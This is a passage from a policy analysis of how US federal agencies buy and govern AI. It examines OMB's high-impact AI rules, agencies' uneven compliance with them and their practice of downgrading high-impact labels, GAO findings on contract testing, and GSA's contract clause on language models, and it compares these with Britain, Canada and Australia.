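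*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to AI, supports looser buying in one respect. It compares two types of competition that a US Air Force research programme ran at the same time. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the product it wanted, while in open ones firms proposed their own ideas. Open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of the technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology but increased lock-in to the programme.

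That is a good argument for letting AI vendors propose solutions that officials haven't thought of. But the researchers measured innovation and adoption, so their results don't show that the solutions were safe. Leaving the solution open can also make testing harder, because an agency that hasn't said what it wants will struggle to define failure in advance. This was the problem with the early contracts for Maven, the military's system for finding targets in imagery.

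### Agreements outside the standard rules

Congress lets the Defense Department and certain other agencies sign "other transaction agreements", which the FAR generally doesn't cover. The department can use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. In July 2025, it awarded four of these agreements, each worth up to $200 million, to leading AI companies to speed up its adoption of advanced AI.

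Agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation attract companies that don't normally sell to the government. Such companies often worry about losing intellectual property, waiting too long for an award or having to set up a special accounting system for government work. These agreements can ease all three concerns.

But such an agreement also leaves out the FAR's standard clauses unless the two sides add them. The department could use this freedom to negotiate stricter testing than any standard clause requires. It could also sign an agreement with very few terms on testing, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. GAO has found that these agreements risk less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. That makes them an awkward fit for high-impact AI, where OMB's guidance says agencies may need more transparency.

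The Air Force used another arrangement, a partnership intermediary agreement, to support the development of its own chatbot, NIPRGPT. Under the agreement, a non-federal partner, the Wright Brothers Institute, provided expert help in assessing the technology.

### Deals that GSA negotiates once

Most civilian agencies have a different fast route: they can order from a deal that GSA has already negotiated. In August 2025, GSA reported OneGov agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for use across government. A month earlier, OMB had told agencies to consolidate their buying through GSA, and the rewritten FAR generally requires them to use government-wide contracts in certain circumstances. In October 2026, GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland software firm named (US)AI (Konkel 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small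 business*). The firm will offer discounts on licences and pilots until the end of September 2028.

An agency that orders this way skips much of the solicitation and most of the price negotiation. GSA says that OneGov brings transparent pricing, simpler buying, stronger cybersecurity protections and access to leading models. Those benefits are real, but they don't show whether a model can do the particular job an agency has in mind. An agency in a hurry could easily assume that because GSA approved the deal, it also approved the agency's planned use of the model.

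GSA has gone further with USAi, its own platform, which gives agencies access to several companies' models for chat and administrative work. GSA officials told GAO that they test the leading models' performance and track the results, partly to judge whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. They are also testing reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for the platform. GSA wrote contract language on who owns the data and limited how vendors can access chat records. It preferred to pay by usage rather than by licence because it doesn't expect most employees to use the platform much.

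Staff at an agency that joins USAi get a tool that has already been tested, and the agency doesn't have to run its own competition. The tests are general, though, and GSA officials said that high-impact uses need additional testing and continued monitoring, which the agency running the system is still responsible for.

### A faster security check

Buying a product quickly doesn't help much if it then has to wait for security approval. FedRAMP, the shared security assessment for cloud services, has long been one of the slower steps. In March 2025, GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which aims to replace much of the written documentation with automated checks. Vendors in its first pilot didn't need a federal agency to sponsor them. The sponsorship requirement had been a particular obstacle for companies with no federal customers, because it is hard to win one without an authorisation.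 In August 2025, GSA said it would give priority to AI chat services designed for routine use by federal staff.

Automated checks may well be better than a long document because a vendor can rerun them after each update. The faster track skips paperwork and a sponsor's early scrutiny, but it neither adds nor removes tests of whether the AI gives correct answers.

### A shorter rulebook

The rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the broadest attempt to speed up government buying. The FAR Council has released new model text part by part and asked each agency to adopt it through a class deviation within 30 days. At the Commerce Department, Bradley's *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53* is a single memorandum that replaced 14 earlier ones. Most parts took effect on 15 January 2026, a month later than first planned, though some, such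 as the rules on competition, had applied since mid-2025.

Some of the deletions address common complaints. The FAR no longer lists market research techniques that buyers must use. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs had partly blamed their long waits on market research requirements, so this change could help them. Acquisition plans also no longer need to contain specific elements, although Bradley told staff that "there should still be forethought in what is being procured".

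The change to acquisition plans carries some risk for AI. The old list of elements included, where applicable, the testing that the contractor and the government would do. A contracting officer buying a language model for the first time could easily leave out testing if the template doesn't mention it. An experienced buyer will think of testing without a list, and the US evidence suggests that most officials use their freedom well, but that evidence is about purchases that officials understood.

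The Niskanen Center worries that cutting common rules too far will bring back separate rules for each agency. That could slow buying down, because vendors would have to learn each agency's rules. A company could also be required to test an AI product for one agency but not for another.

The rewrite isn't permanent yet. The council opened formal rulemaking in June 2026 with four proposed rules on subjects including competition, acquisition planning, contract terminations and protests (losing bidders' legal challenges to awards), according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*. A second batch followed. Commerce's deviation will stay in force until the department rescinds it or the FAR includes the new text. Nobody seems to have measured yet whether the rewrite has made buying faster or better.

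### What FEMA gave up

FEMA's disaster-planning tool shows what an agency can lose by buying quickly. The tool, Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities, used generative AI to help draft parts of local hazard mitigation plans, which set out how communities will reduce damage from future disasters. To meet its deadlines, FEMA ordered the tool through GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, on terms already set.

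As a result, officials couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after award, which they had wanted in order to improve its planning features. FEMA could presumably have run its own tests, but it would have needed people with the right skills, and the vendor might have had no duty to fix the problems they found.

Whether this was a bad trade-off depends on how people used the drafts. If local planners read every draft closely and corrected it, the missing tests would matter much less than for a system that recommends which benefits claims to approve. FEMA had stopped using the tool by February 2026. GAO gives no reason, so the missing tests may not have been the cause.

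Contracts can lack important terms for reasons other than haste. FEMA also bought a system that assesses damage to buildings from aerial images. Officials didn't obtain certain data rights at award, and later found that they couldn't share the system's outputs with state and federal partners. GAO doesn't attribute this to a deadline, and the team might have left out the same rights even with more time if nobody had thought of them.

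### Conditions written in advance

If GSA had already negotiated a duty to support testing after award, FEMA could have met its deadline and still had its tests done. The main advantage of putting safety conditions into the contract vehicle is that the slow work is finished before any agency is in a hurry.

Officials working on the veterans' claims system told GAO that government-wide standard contract language would help them hold vendors accountable for security risks. Officials at all the agencies GAO selected said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI, and that vetted terms would help. GSA's experience with USAi suggests that such terms are practical, since its officials reused contract terms that had worked in earlier AI purchases.

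A government-wide contract can't contain a test for every use, however. A general test of chatbots wouldn't show whether a draft disaster plan covers a particular town's flood risks. One solution is for the main contract to require the vendor to give access for testing, hand over the relevant records and correct failures, while each order sets out the agency's own test and pass mark. This would save negotiating time but wouldn't solve the shortage of experts, because the agency would still need someone able to write the test.

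Small trial purchases are another way to combine speed with testing. Maven's officials learned to award relatively small contracts to several vendors and test their products before committing to a larger purchase. Trying a product first also makes it easier to reject. In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a system for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in survey responses before it went into production, because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the extra cost.

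The department didn't write down what it had learned from that system, even though it has several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined closely had recorded such lessons. Without these records, GSA will have trouble identifying which terms belong in a government-wide contract. OMB wants agencies to share contract language through a GSA repository. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, said it would update its guidance by July 2026 to include collecting lessons.

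Research on thresholds also suggests that buyers tend to move toward whichever route has the fewest conditions. Colombia bans most direct contracting in the four months before a presidential election. Direct contracting more than triples in the two weeks before each ban starts, and small purchases rise by 18% during the ban. If GSA's schedule required testing and another quick route didn't, some hurried officials would probably take the other route. Every fast route, including the agreements outside the FAR, would therefore need to contain the basic duties. GSA can't add duties to those agreements, so the Defense Department would have to negotiate them into each one.

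## Rules that bind the buying agency, and how far they are followed

A safety condition gets into a contract only if someone at the agency asks for it, so OMB issues memoranda setting out what agency staff must do when they buy and use AI. These duties are fairly demanding as written, but agencies have met them unevenly and can avoid most of them by deciding that a system isn't "high-impact".

### The memoranda of 2024 and 2025

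The current rules grew out of two Biden administration memoranda. M-24-10, from March 2024, covered how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, from that autumn, covered how they buy it. From December 2024, M-24-10 required agencies to report which of their AI systems affected people's rights or safety and to apply minimum practices to those systems. Agencies also had to stop using any system they couldn't bring into compliance, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

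OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses of AI, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). Agencies said they had struggled with independent evaluations and impact assessments.

On 3 April 2025, the Trump administration replaced both memoranda. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers using AI, and Vought's M-25-22 covers buying it. Their tone is much more favourable to adoption, but they still require agencies to identify their riskiest uses and either apply minimum practices or stop those uses.

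### What an agency owes for high-impact AI

OMB defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on specified interests, including civil rights, health and safety, and access to jobs, housing, credit or government services. It also presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, hiring, detecting benefits fraud and several kinds of police work.

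Before the benefits agency launches its claims reader, its staff must test the system in a way that reflects real conditions. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, the staff can query the service and study the answers, or send the vendor test cases and get the results back. They must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, costs and data, and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

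After launch, the agency must keep monitoring the system, including for problems that updates introduce. It must train the staff who act on the system's recommendations and make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene. Claimants should be able to get a prompt human review and appeal, and users and the public should be able to give feedback, but OMB requires these last two only where "appropriate".

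Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these practices. They had to safely discontinue any high-impact use that did not follow them.

The rules allow two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but only after concluding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. Pilots are exempt if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer, though the agency should still apply the practices where it can.

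The minimum practices don't apply to the intelligence agencies, and neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system. OMB can ask for an agency's records and hold reviews, but M-25-21 contains no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline and keeps using the AI. OMB also wrote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably couldn't enforce it in court.

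### What an agency owes when it buys

M-25-22 applies to contracts resulting from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025. It also applies to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew or extend them after that date.

The memorandum does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally, such as a chatbot that a consultant uses to draft a report when the contract did not call for one. Agencies only have to decide whether some solicitations should require vendors to disclose such use.

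Vought's wording varies from "must" to "are encouraged to", and the strength of a duty often depends on the phase of the purchase.

| Phase | What agencies must do | What agencies should do, or what Vought only encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | Identify foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, judge whether any is likely to be high-impact | Convene a team of officials with relevant expertise |
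| Market research | No firm duty | See detailed demonstrations in conditions close to real use, and define requirements by results |
| Solicitation | Disclose a likely high-impact use when practicable, and tell vendors what documentation such a use will require | Ask for terms that make it easier to change vendor |
| Selection and award | Test the systems on offer as far as practicable; secure the right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly; make sure the contract supports the minimum practices for high-impact uses | Reassess risks before choosing; require vendors to monitor performance and correct unacceptable behaviour |
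| Running the contract | Obtain an authorisation to operate, and oversee the system under the contract's terms | Check periodically that the system is worth its cost, and set criteria for retiring it |
| Closeout | No firm duty | Work with the vendor to recover data and other assets |

Some duties that seem mandatory can be read as optional. Vought wrote that agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable" test the systems that vendors propose, but GAO summarised this as something agencies are "encouraged" to do. A contracting officer with two weeks to make an award could easily read it the same way.

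The right to test after award applies to every AI contract the memorandum covers. These contracts must also describe how the vendor tests its own system, and they can't stop officials from sharing the results inside the agency.

Other duties depend on whether the AI is high-impact, a term the two memoranda define slightly differently. Under M-25-21, the AI's output need only be "a principal basis" for a decision. A footnote in M-25-22 describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis", while stating that the definition is the same. A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so an official who worked only from M-25-22 might wrongly conclude that the claims reader isn't high-impact.

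Neither memorandum sets a pass mark for tests or a deadline for vendors to report a failure. Agencies have to write those into their own contracts.

### The deadline of April 2026

Public evidence on compliance comes mainly from the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish each year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses for 2025 and labelled 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact. Procurement matters a lot because contractors were involved in 72% of the fully operational uses for which agencies reported who developed the AI.

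The inventories are weak evidence because agencies report on their own AI use. In an earlier audit, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* reports that each use is typically described in a single sentence. Still, the inventories show what agencies are willing to disclose, and in the 2025 inventories over 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required risk information.

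Most of those inventories came out before the deadline, so agencies still had some time to finish. After the deadline passed, the federal technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and their answers varied a lot (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the most compliance work to do and completed the most. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, including AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, which made them exempt. This is some of the best evidence that the deadline changed an agency's behavior, although FedScoop didn't report whether the VA retired or moved those four because they had failed to comply.

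The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every AI use that didn't meet the standards. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and that nobody had completed an independent review. The State Department retired one high-impact use and gave no information about an appeal process for the other two.

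The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that a records management system was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy decided the same about two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. The EPA hadn't yet met all the requirements for the one high-impact use it had in operation. GSA published an inventory without risk levels, so outsiders can't tell which of its uses the deadline covered.

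Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services (HHS), Commerce and Transportation neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Justice and Homeland Security have more high-impact AI uses than any department except the VA. Homeland Security had been partially shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse because everyone had known the deadline for a year.

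Agencies had known about most of the requirements for longer than that. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, pointed out that they had been working on similar practices since M-24-10 came out in March 2024.

Homeland Security's delay had practical consequences. In January 2026, it listed Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints, as high-impact. Officers had been using the app since May 2025, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hadn't finished an impact assessment, set up monitoring or created a way to appeal, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Agencies are supposed to complete the assessment before deploying such a system.

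### What Homeland Security changed in July

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard information for its more than 50 high-impact uses. Under OMB's rule, the department should have switched off any non-compliant use on 3 April. Anex-Ries asked what had been happening with these systems between April and July, which the inventory doesn't show.

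The department retired four uses. One was the "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people with pending immigration cases were to abscond. ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool it had introduced in January. Both were high-impact uses. The inventory update doesn't show that the rules caused either decision, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't helped.

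Other changes made the record worse. ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". The exemption may be fair if ICE has really limited the tool to a small trial, but ICE gave no explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted safeguard information it had already filled in. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this possibly the most troubling entry.

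One label moved the other way when the Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool called "Answer Engine" to high-impact. The agency described the tool's safeguards but said an appeal process wasn't applicable. Bowman questioned this because a mistake could stop somebody from travelling or lead to their detention.

It is less clear whether the other four departments have caught up since April.

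### How a label removes the duty

Once an AI use loses its high-impact label, none of the minimum practices apply to it. To remove the label from a use in one of the 15 categories presumed to be high-impact, an official must explain in writing to the chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. The agency should publish a summary of the decision, and OMB can ask to see it. This is much less work than a waiver, which needs a risk assessment specific to the system, a report to OMB and a new certification every year.

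Agencies seem to have noticed the difference between getting a waiver and determining that a use is not high-impact. In April, FedScoop found that one of the few waivers in use was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a search tool that the Department of Energy had classed as not high-impact anyway. By contrast, 110 uses in the government-wide inventory were presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

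Agencies usually justify not treating an AI system as high-impact by saying that a person makes the decision, so the AI isn't a principal basis for it. OMB wrote that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but added in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. Agencies have relied heavily on the footnote's reasoning.

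The presumption is also weaker than it was in 2024. Brookings describes the earlier test as whether the AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. OMB now presumes that AI in the 15 categories is high-impact only if it "serves as a principal basis" for the agency's decision. An agency can therefore avoid the presumption by denying that the AI is a principal basis for its decision, even though the presumption was meant to take that for granted.

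Brookings could match more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 (85%) kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. More than half of the 32 were downgraded because the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label.

Some downgrades are sensible. Copilot is a general office assistant, and it would be odd to require an appeals process when someone uses it to tidy up an email. The EPA's records system may be similar. Downgrades are harder to judge when the AI narrows down what the human sees or suggests the answer.

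FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that HHS lists only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at the VA. None of the four uses that HHS flagged as risky in 2024 is in the category now. One of them processed reports about the safety of migrant children released from government care and recommended which reports staff should look at first. A very similar entry for 2025 describes a tool that only extracts data and checks that forms are complete.

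The two-sentence justification doesn't make clear whether HHS removed the recommendations themselves or only their mention in the description. The new label could be right if the recommendations are gone, and the old rules may even have led to a safer design. But if only the description changed, the children lost a safeguard.

HHS listed both of its remaining high-impact uses as not yet deployed, so by its own account it had nothing to switch off at the April deadline. But in the entry for one of them, a tool that checks the identity of people applying for health coverage, HHS also reported that a contractor began using it in 2024.

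The high-impact label also affects the contract, because Vought requires contracts to support the minimum practices only for high-impact uses. If a buyer decides early that the claims reader isn't high-impact, the vendor may never have to supply the information needed for an impact assessment. The chief AI officer can overrule that decision later, but by then the agency has signed the contract and has to bargain for the information.

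### Hiring and fraud detection

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has adopted the narrower reading in guidance. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memorandum of 27 August, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. These include screening résumés and summarising candidates, even though pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM consulted OMB, but said the views were OPM's own and that agencies had to make their own determinations.

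OPM's reasoning is more careful than most of the explanations in the inventories. If an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion, the official's reasoning justifies the decision, and the AI isn't a principal basis for it. If officials just ratify the AI's output, the use is high-impact regardless of the formal procedure. OPM told agencies to look at how the work is actually done, and said that a recorded reason that only repeats the AI's doesn't count as independent.

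These conditions, however, remove much of the reason for using the AI. An official who reads the whole application and would reach the same result without the summary saves some time on searching but little on judging. Hiring currently takes 87 days on average, and OPM wants agencies to do it in 80, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee*. Under that pressure, some officials will start to trust the summary, and the use will become high-impact without anybody changing its label.

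Staff cuts make this more likely. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of the cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If agencies don't have the staff for human review, they can't honestly use it as the reason to skip the other safeguards.

OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, made a fair point when he wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Clear guidance may get useful tools into service, and Anex-Ries called it generally a positive step. But Anex-Ries also told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, 2026) that AI that assesses candidates and makes recommendations will strongly affect who gets hired, and that agencies can now use it without the minimum practices.

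An agency could test whether human review of AI output works. It could give some reviewers a sample of applications without the AI's output and see whether they reach the same conclusions as colleagues who have it. It could also plant wrong summaries and count how many the reviewers catch. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) asks for sampling and quality checks in some cases, and says agencies should revisit a determination if tests show that the review isn't working. Agencies don't have to include such results in their determinations or in the inventories they publish.

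Outside checks on which AI uses agencies label high-impact are rare, but the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) made one. The SBA signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In April, it was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. SBA managers said the Palantir model, which could flag loans as fraudulent, didn't qualify, but the inspector general thought it did, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

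The pilot wasn't in the SBA's inventory, and the agency had no working process for identifying high-impact uses. It also hadn't convened its AI governance board, more than a year after OMB's deadline for large agencies to do so. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying such uses. It had already announced in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir.

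An inspector general can question managers and compare a contract with the inventory, which journalists and nonprofits generally can't do, so this review was a better check than the inventories alone. It took months, though, and the inspector general can recommend changes but can't switch the model off.

### Too few experts, and few written lessons

Agencies sometimes fail to comply simply because they lack people who can do the work. The best evidence on this is GAO's review of AI purchases, published ten days after the April deadline. GAO's auditors studied 13 purchases in depth, reading 44 contracts and agreements at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the VA and GSA. They also interviewed officials at those agencies and at the Commerce Department.

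GAO chose the 13 contracts to cover different kinds of AI, contract and stage of purchase, so its findings can't be generalised to all federal AI buying. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before M-25-22 was issued, so they show the problems Vought was trying to solve but not whether the memorandum has solved them.

All five agencies had the shortage of technical experts that hampered the veterans' claims purchase, and all five struggled to work out how to test AI. Vought's instruction to involve specialists early only helps if the agency employs them.

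Job listings suggest that agencies are not catching up. Brookings found that just over 1,600 of the more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016 mentioned AI skills. The annual number rose to 318 in 2024, but agencies have listed only 160 full-time AI roles since the start of 2025. Many recent hires were still on probation when the administration cut the workforce, which made them easier to dismiss. The inventories don't show how many of them left.

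Agencies could make up for some of this by learning from each other, but none of the four was systematically collecting lessons to put in the shared GSA repository. Officials said their policies didn't require it, and GAO's review of the policies confirmed this. FEMA staff, for example, had found that a damage-assessment model could not reliably tell types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but didn't write the problem down, and FEMA later chose to use the vendor for another 12 months.

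An OMB memorandum can have little effect on an actual purchase, partly because agencies have to turn it into their own policies, which are what staff follow. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their buying policies. GAO found earlier that the VA had missed the chance to save billions of dollars because it hadn't fully implemented OMB's instructions on a different purchasing reform.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

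Other governments have also placed duties on their own agencies, and their early compliance figures are no better than the American ones. The figures are hard to compare because each government counts something different.

Since February 2024, Britain has required central government departments to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. A record explains what the tool does, who supplied it and how staff oversee it. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments and other public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. The compliance rate can't be calculated without a full list of the tools in use. A department can also publish an honest record of a tool that it has barely tested.

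Australia's policy on AI in government took effect in September 2024. Agencies had to name an accountable official within 90 days and publish a statement on their use of AI within six months. Academic researchers later searched the websites of 224 agencies and found statements for fewer than half, though the policy didn't require all 224 to publish one. A revised policy from December 2025 adds impact assessments for certain uses.

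Canada's rules come closest to the American minimum practices. Since 2020, its directive on automated decision-making has required departments to complete a questionnaire called an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result before a system goes live. The answers produce a score that puts the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human making the final decision.

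Canadian federal departments have also published few assessments. By the spring of 2024 they had published fewer than 20, while researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had listed about 300 uses of AI in the federal government. Many of those uses would have been outside the directive, which covers only systems involved in administrative decisions.

Canada's definition avoids the main American loophole because it includes technology that assists a human decision-maker as well as technology that replaces one. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested a similar test to FedScoop, arguing that officials can find it very hard to say whether AI is a principal basis for a decision but much easier to say whether it is part of the process. That test would cover the SBA's fraud model and the résumé screeners, but also many minor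 tools, so the duties would need to vary with the risk, as they do in Canada.

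## Contract clauses that bind the vendor

OMB's minimum practices stop applying once an official decides that a system isn't high-impact. A contract clause can be harder to avoid because it binds the vendor and need not depend on that decision. The main example for AI in US federal procurement is GSA's clause on language models, 552.239-7001.

The clause mostly protects the government's data. It also has terms on testing, notice of changes and suspension, but it requires only "reasonable efforts" from vendors on accuracy. A vendor could comply with every data term even if its claims-reading system often recommended rejecting valid claims.

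### Three versions in seven months

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, as part of a planned update, or "refresh", of the Multiple Award Schedule (the working name of the Federal Supply Schedule). Vendors had two weeks to comment, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). After they objected, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and moved the clause from Refresh 31 to Refresh 32, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. In its notice of the refresh, GSA (2026) promised to consider the comments but not to respond to them formally.

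GSA rewrote much of the clause after the law firm Bradley (2026) told vendors in April that the debate over whether it was good policy was largely over. On 17 June GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and in July it held a public listening session. It received more than 75 comments over the summer. According to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, GSA announced the final version on 28 September in memo RGO-2026-01.

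| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the clause | A contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | A GSA contract under which a language model will process government data | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Ban on foreign systems | Screening of foreign ownership according to risk | Foreign-control requirements remain, but vendors need not pass them down for fully open models or open-source components |
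| Which suppliers it reaches | AI service providers that support the contractor | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, because of their role | Subcontractors that handle government data |

GSA conceded most of what vendors had objected to in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes complaints that the first draft covered too much, banned foreign AI and gave the government an unlimited licence. The licence would have let agencies use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose, whatever limits the vendor places on its other customers.

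GSA dropped that requirement in June, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence that replaced it. The June draft also protected material that vendors owned before the contract and let them omit trade secrets from the documentation they owe, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

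Large technology companies still had many objections to the draft in August. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among those that raised problems, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA went ahead with the clause but changed its treatment of open models, its flowdown terms and its definitions of data. PSC had asked for a phased start, but GSA made the clause mandatory three weeks after announcing it. Vendors with existing contracts may have longer to comply.

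*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports mostly relieved reactions to the final text. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had criticized how agencies apply OMB's rules, called it a significant improvement on the drafts and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also saw many improvements but thought that several parts could still deter technology companies from selling to the government. GSA had mostly removed the requirement for "unbiased AI principles", which both vendors and civil liberties groups had opposed.

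### What the clause covers

The final clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product built on one, such as a chatbot, an agent or a document tool. It applies only if the language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The claims reader clearly qualifies, and so does a help-desk chatbot, even though it is not high-impact.

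The clause is "self-deleting", meaning that a contracting officer can include it in a contract and it has no effect if it doesn't fit the facts, for instance because the agency neither requires nor uses the product's language-model features. This could help with AI that arrives in software an agency already has. If the vendor later adds an assistant and staff start putting case files into it, the clause should begin to apply without anybody reopening the contract. But the clause has to be in the contract already, and a contracting officer who sees no AI in a product may not think to include it.

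The final version also expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, whereas the June draft left out some AI embedded in common commercial products, much as Vought's memorandum does. An agency that buys a word processor with a built-in assistant could therefore have no duties under the memorandum, while the vendor has the full set of data duties under the clause. Much will depend on how contracting officers interpret "material feature".

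The clause doesn't cover contractors' internal tools unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. If the benefits agency hires a consultancy to study its backlog and the consultants use a chatbot to draft their report, the final version excludes the chatbot as long as the government doesn't receive or access it. The March draft covered AI that a contractor used to perform the contract, according to Jenner & Block.

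GSA's decision to concede this is understandable. A large share of the companies that sell to the government now use language models somewhere in their work, and a rule covering all of that use would have put AI duties on firms that sell furniture. But the consultants may have the same claim files as the agency's own staff and be just as tempted to paste them into whatever chatbot is open. GSA's clause on language models doesn't forbid that, though other confidentiality terms in the contract may.

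GSA also narrowed the clause's scope, which attracted less attention. Since June the clause has covered only language models, whereas the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), used the broader definition of an AI system in a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act. Face recognition, fraud scores and software that finds objects in images usually run on other kinds of AI, so vendors can sell them through GSA without the clause applying. These are some of the uses most likely to harm someone. The immigration officers' face-matching app and the score that ICE used to predict who would abscond were both on the high-impact list, and neither seems to have depended on a language model.

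The clause's other big limit is that it is written for GSA's own government-wide contract vehicles. According to Alston & Bird, the June draft named the Federal Supply Schedule, the Governmentwide Acquisition Contracts (for IT) and OASIS+ (for professional services). An agency that runs its own competition gets the clause only if its contracting officer copies it into the contract. The clause also doesn't cover the Defense Department's agreements outside the FAR.

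### Who owns what goes in and what comes out

The June draft defined "government data" as everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates in performing the contract. For the claims reader, that would be the claimant's file, the question an official types, the recommendation and any accompanying explanation. The government owns all of it. The vendor can use the data to provide the service, but not to train models for its other customers.

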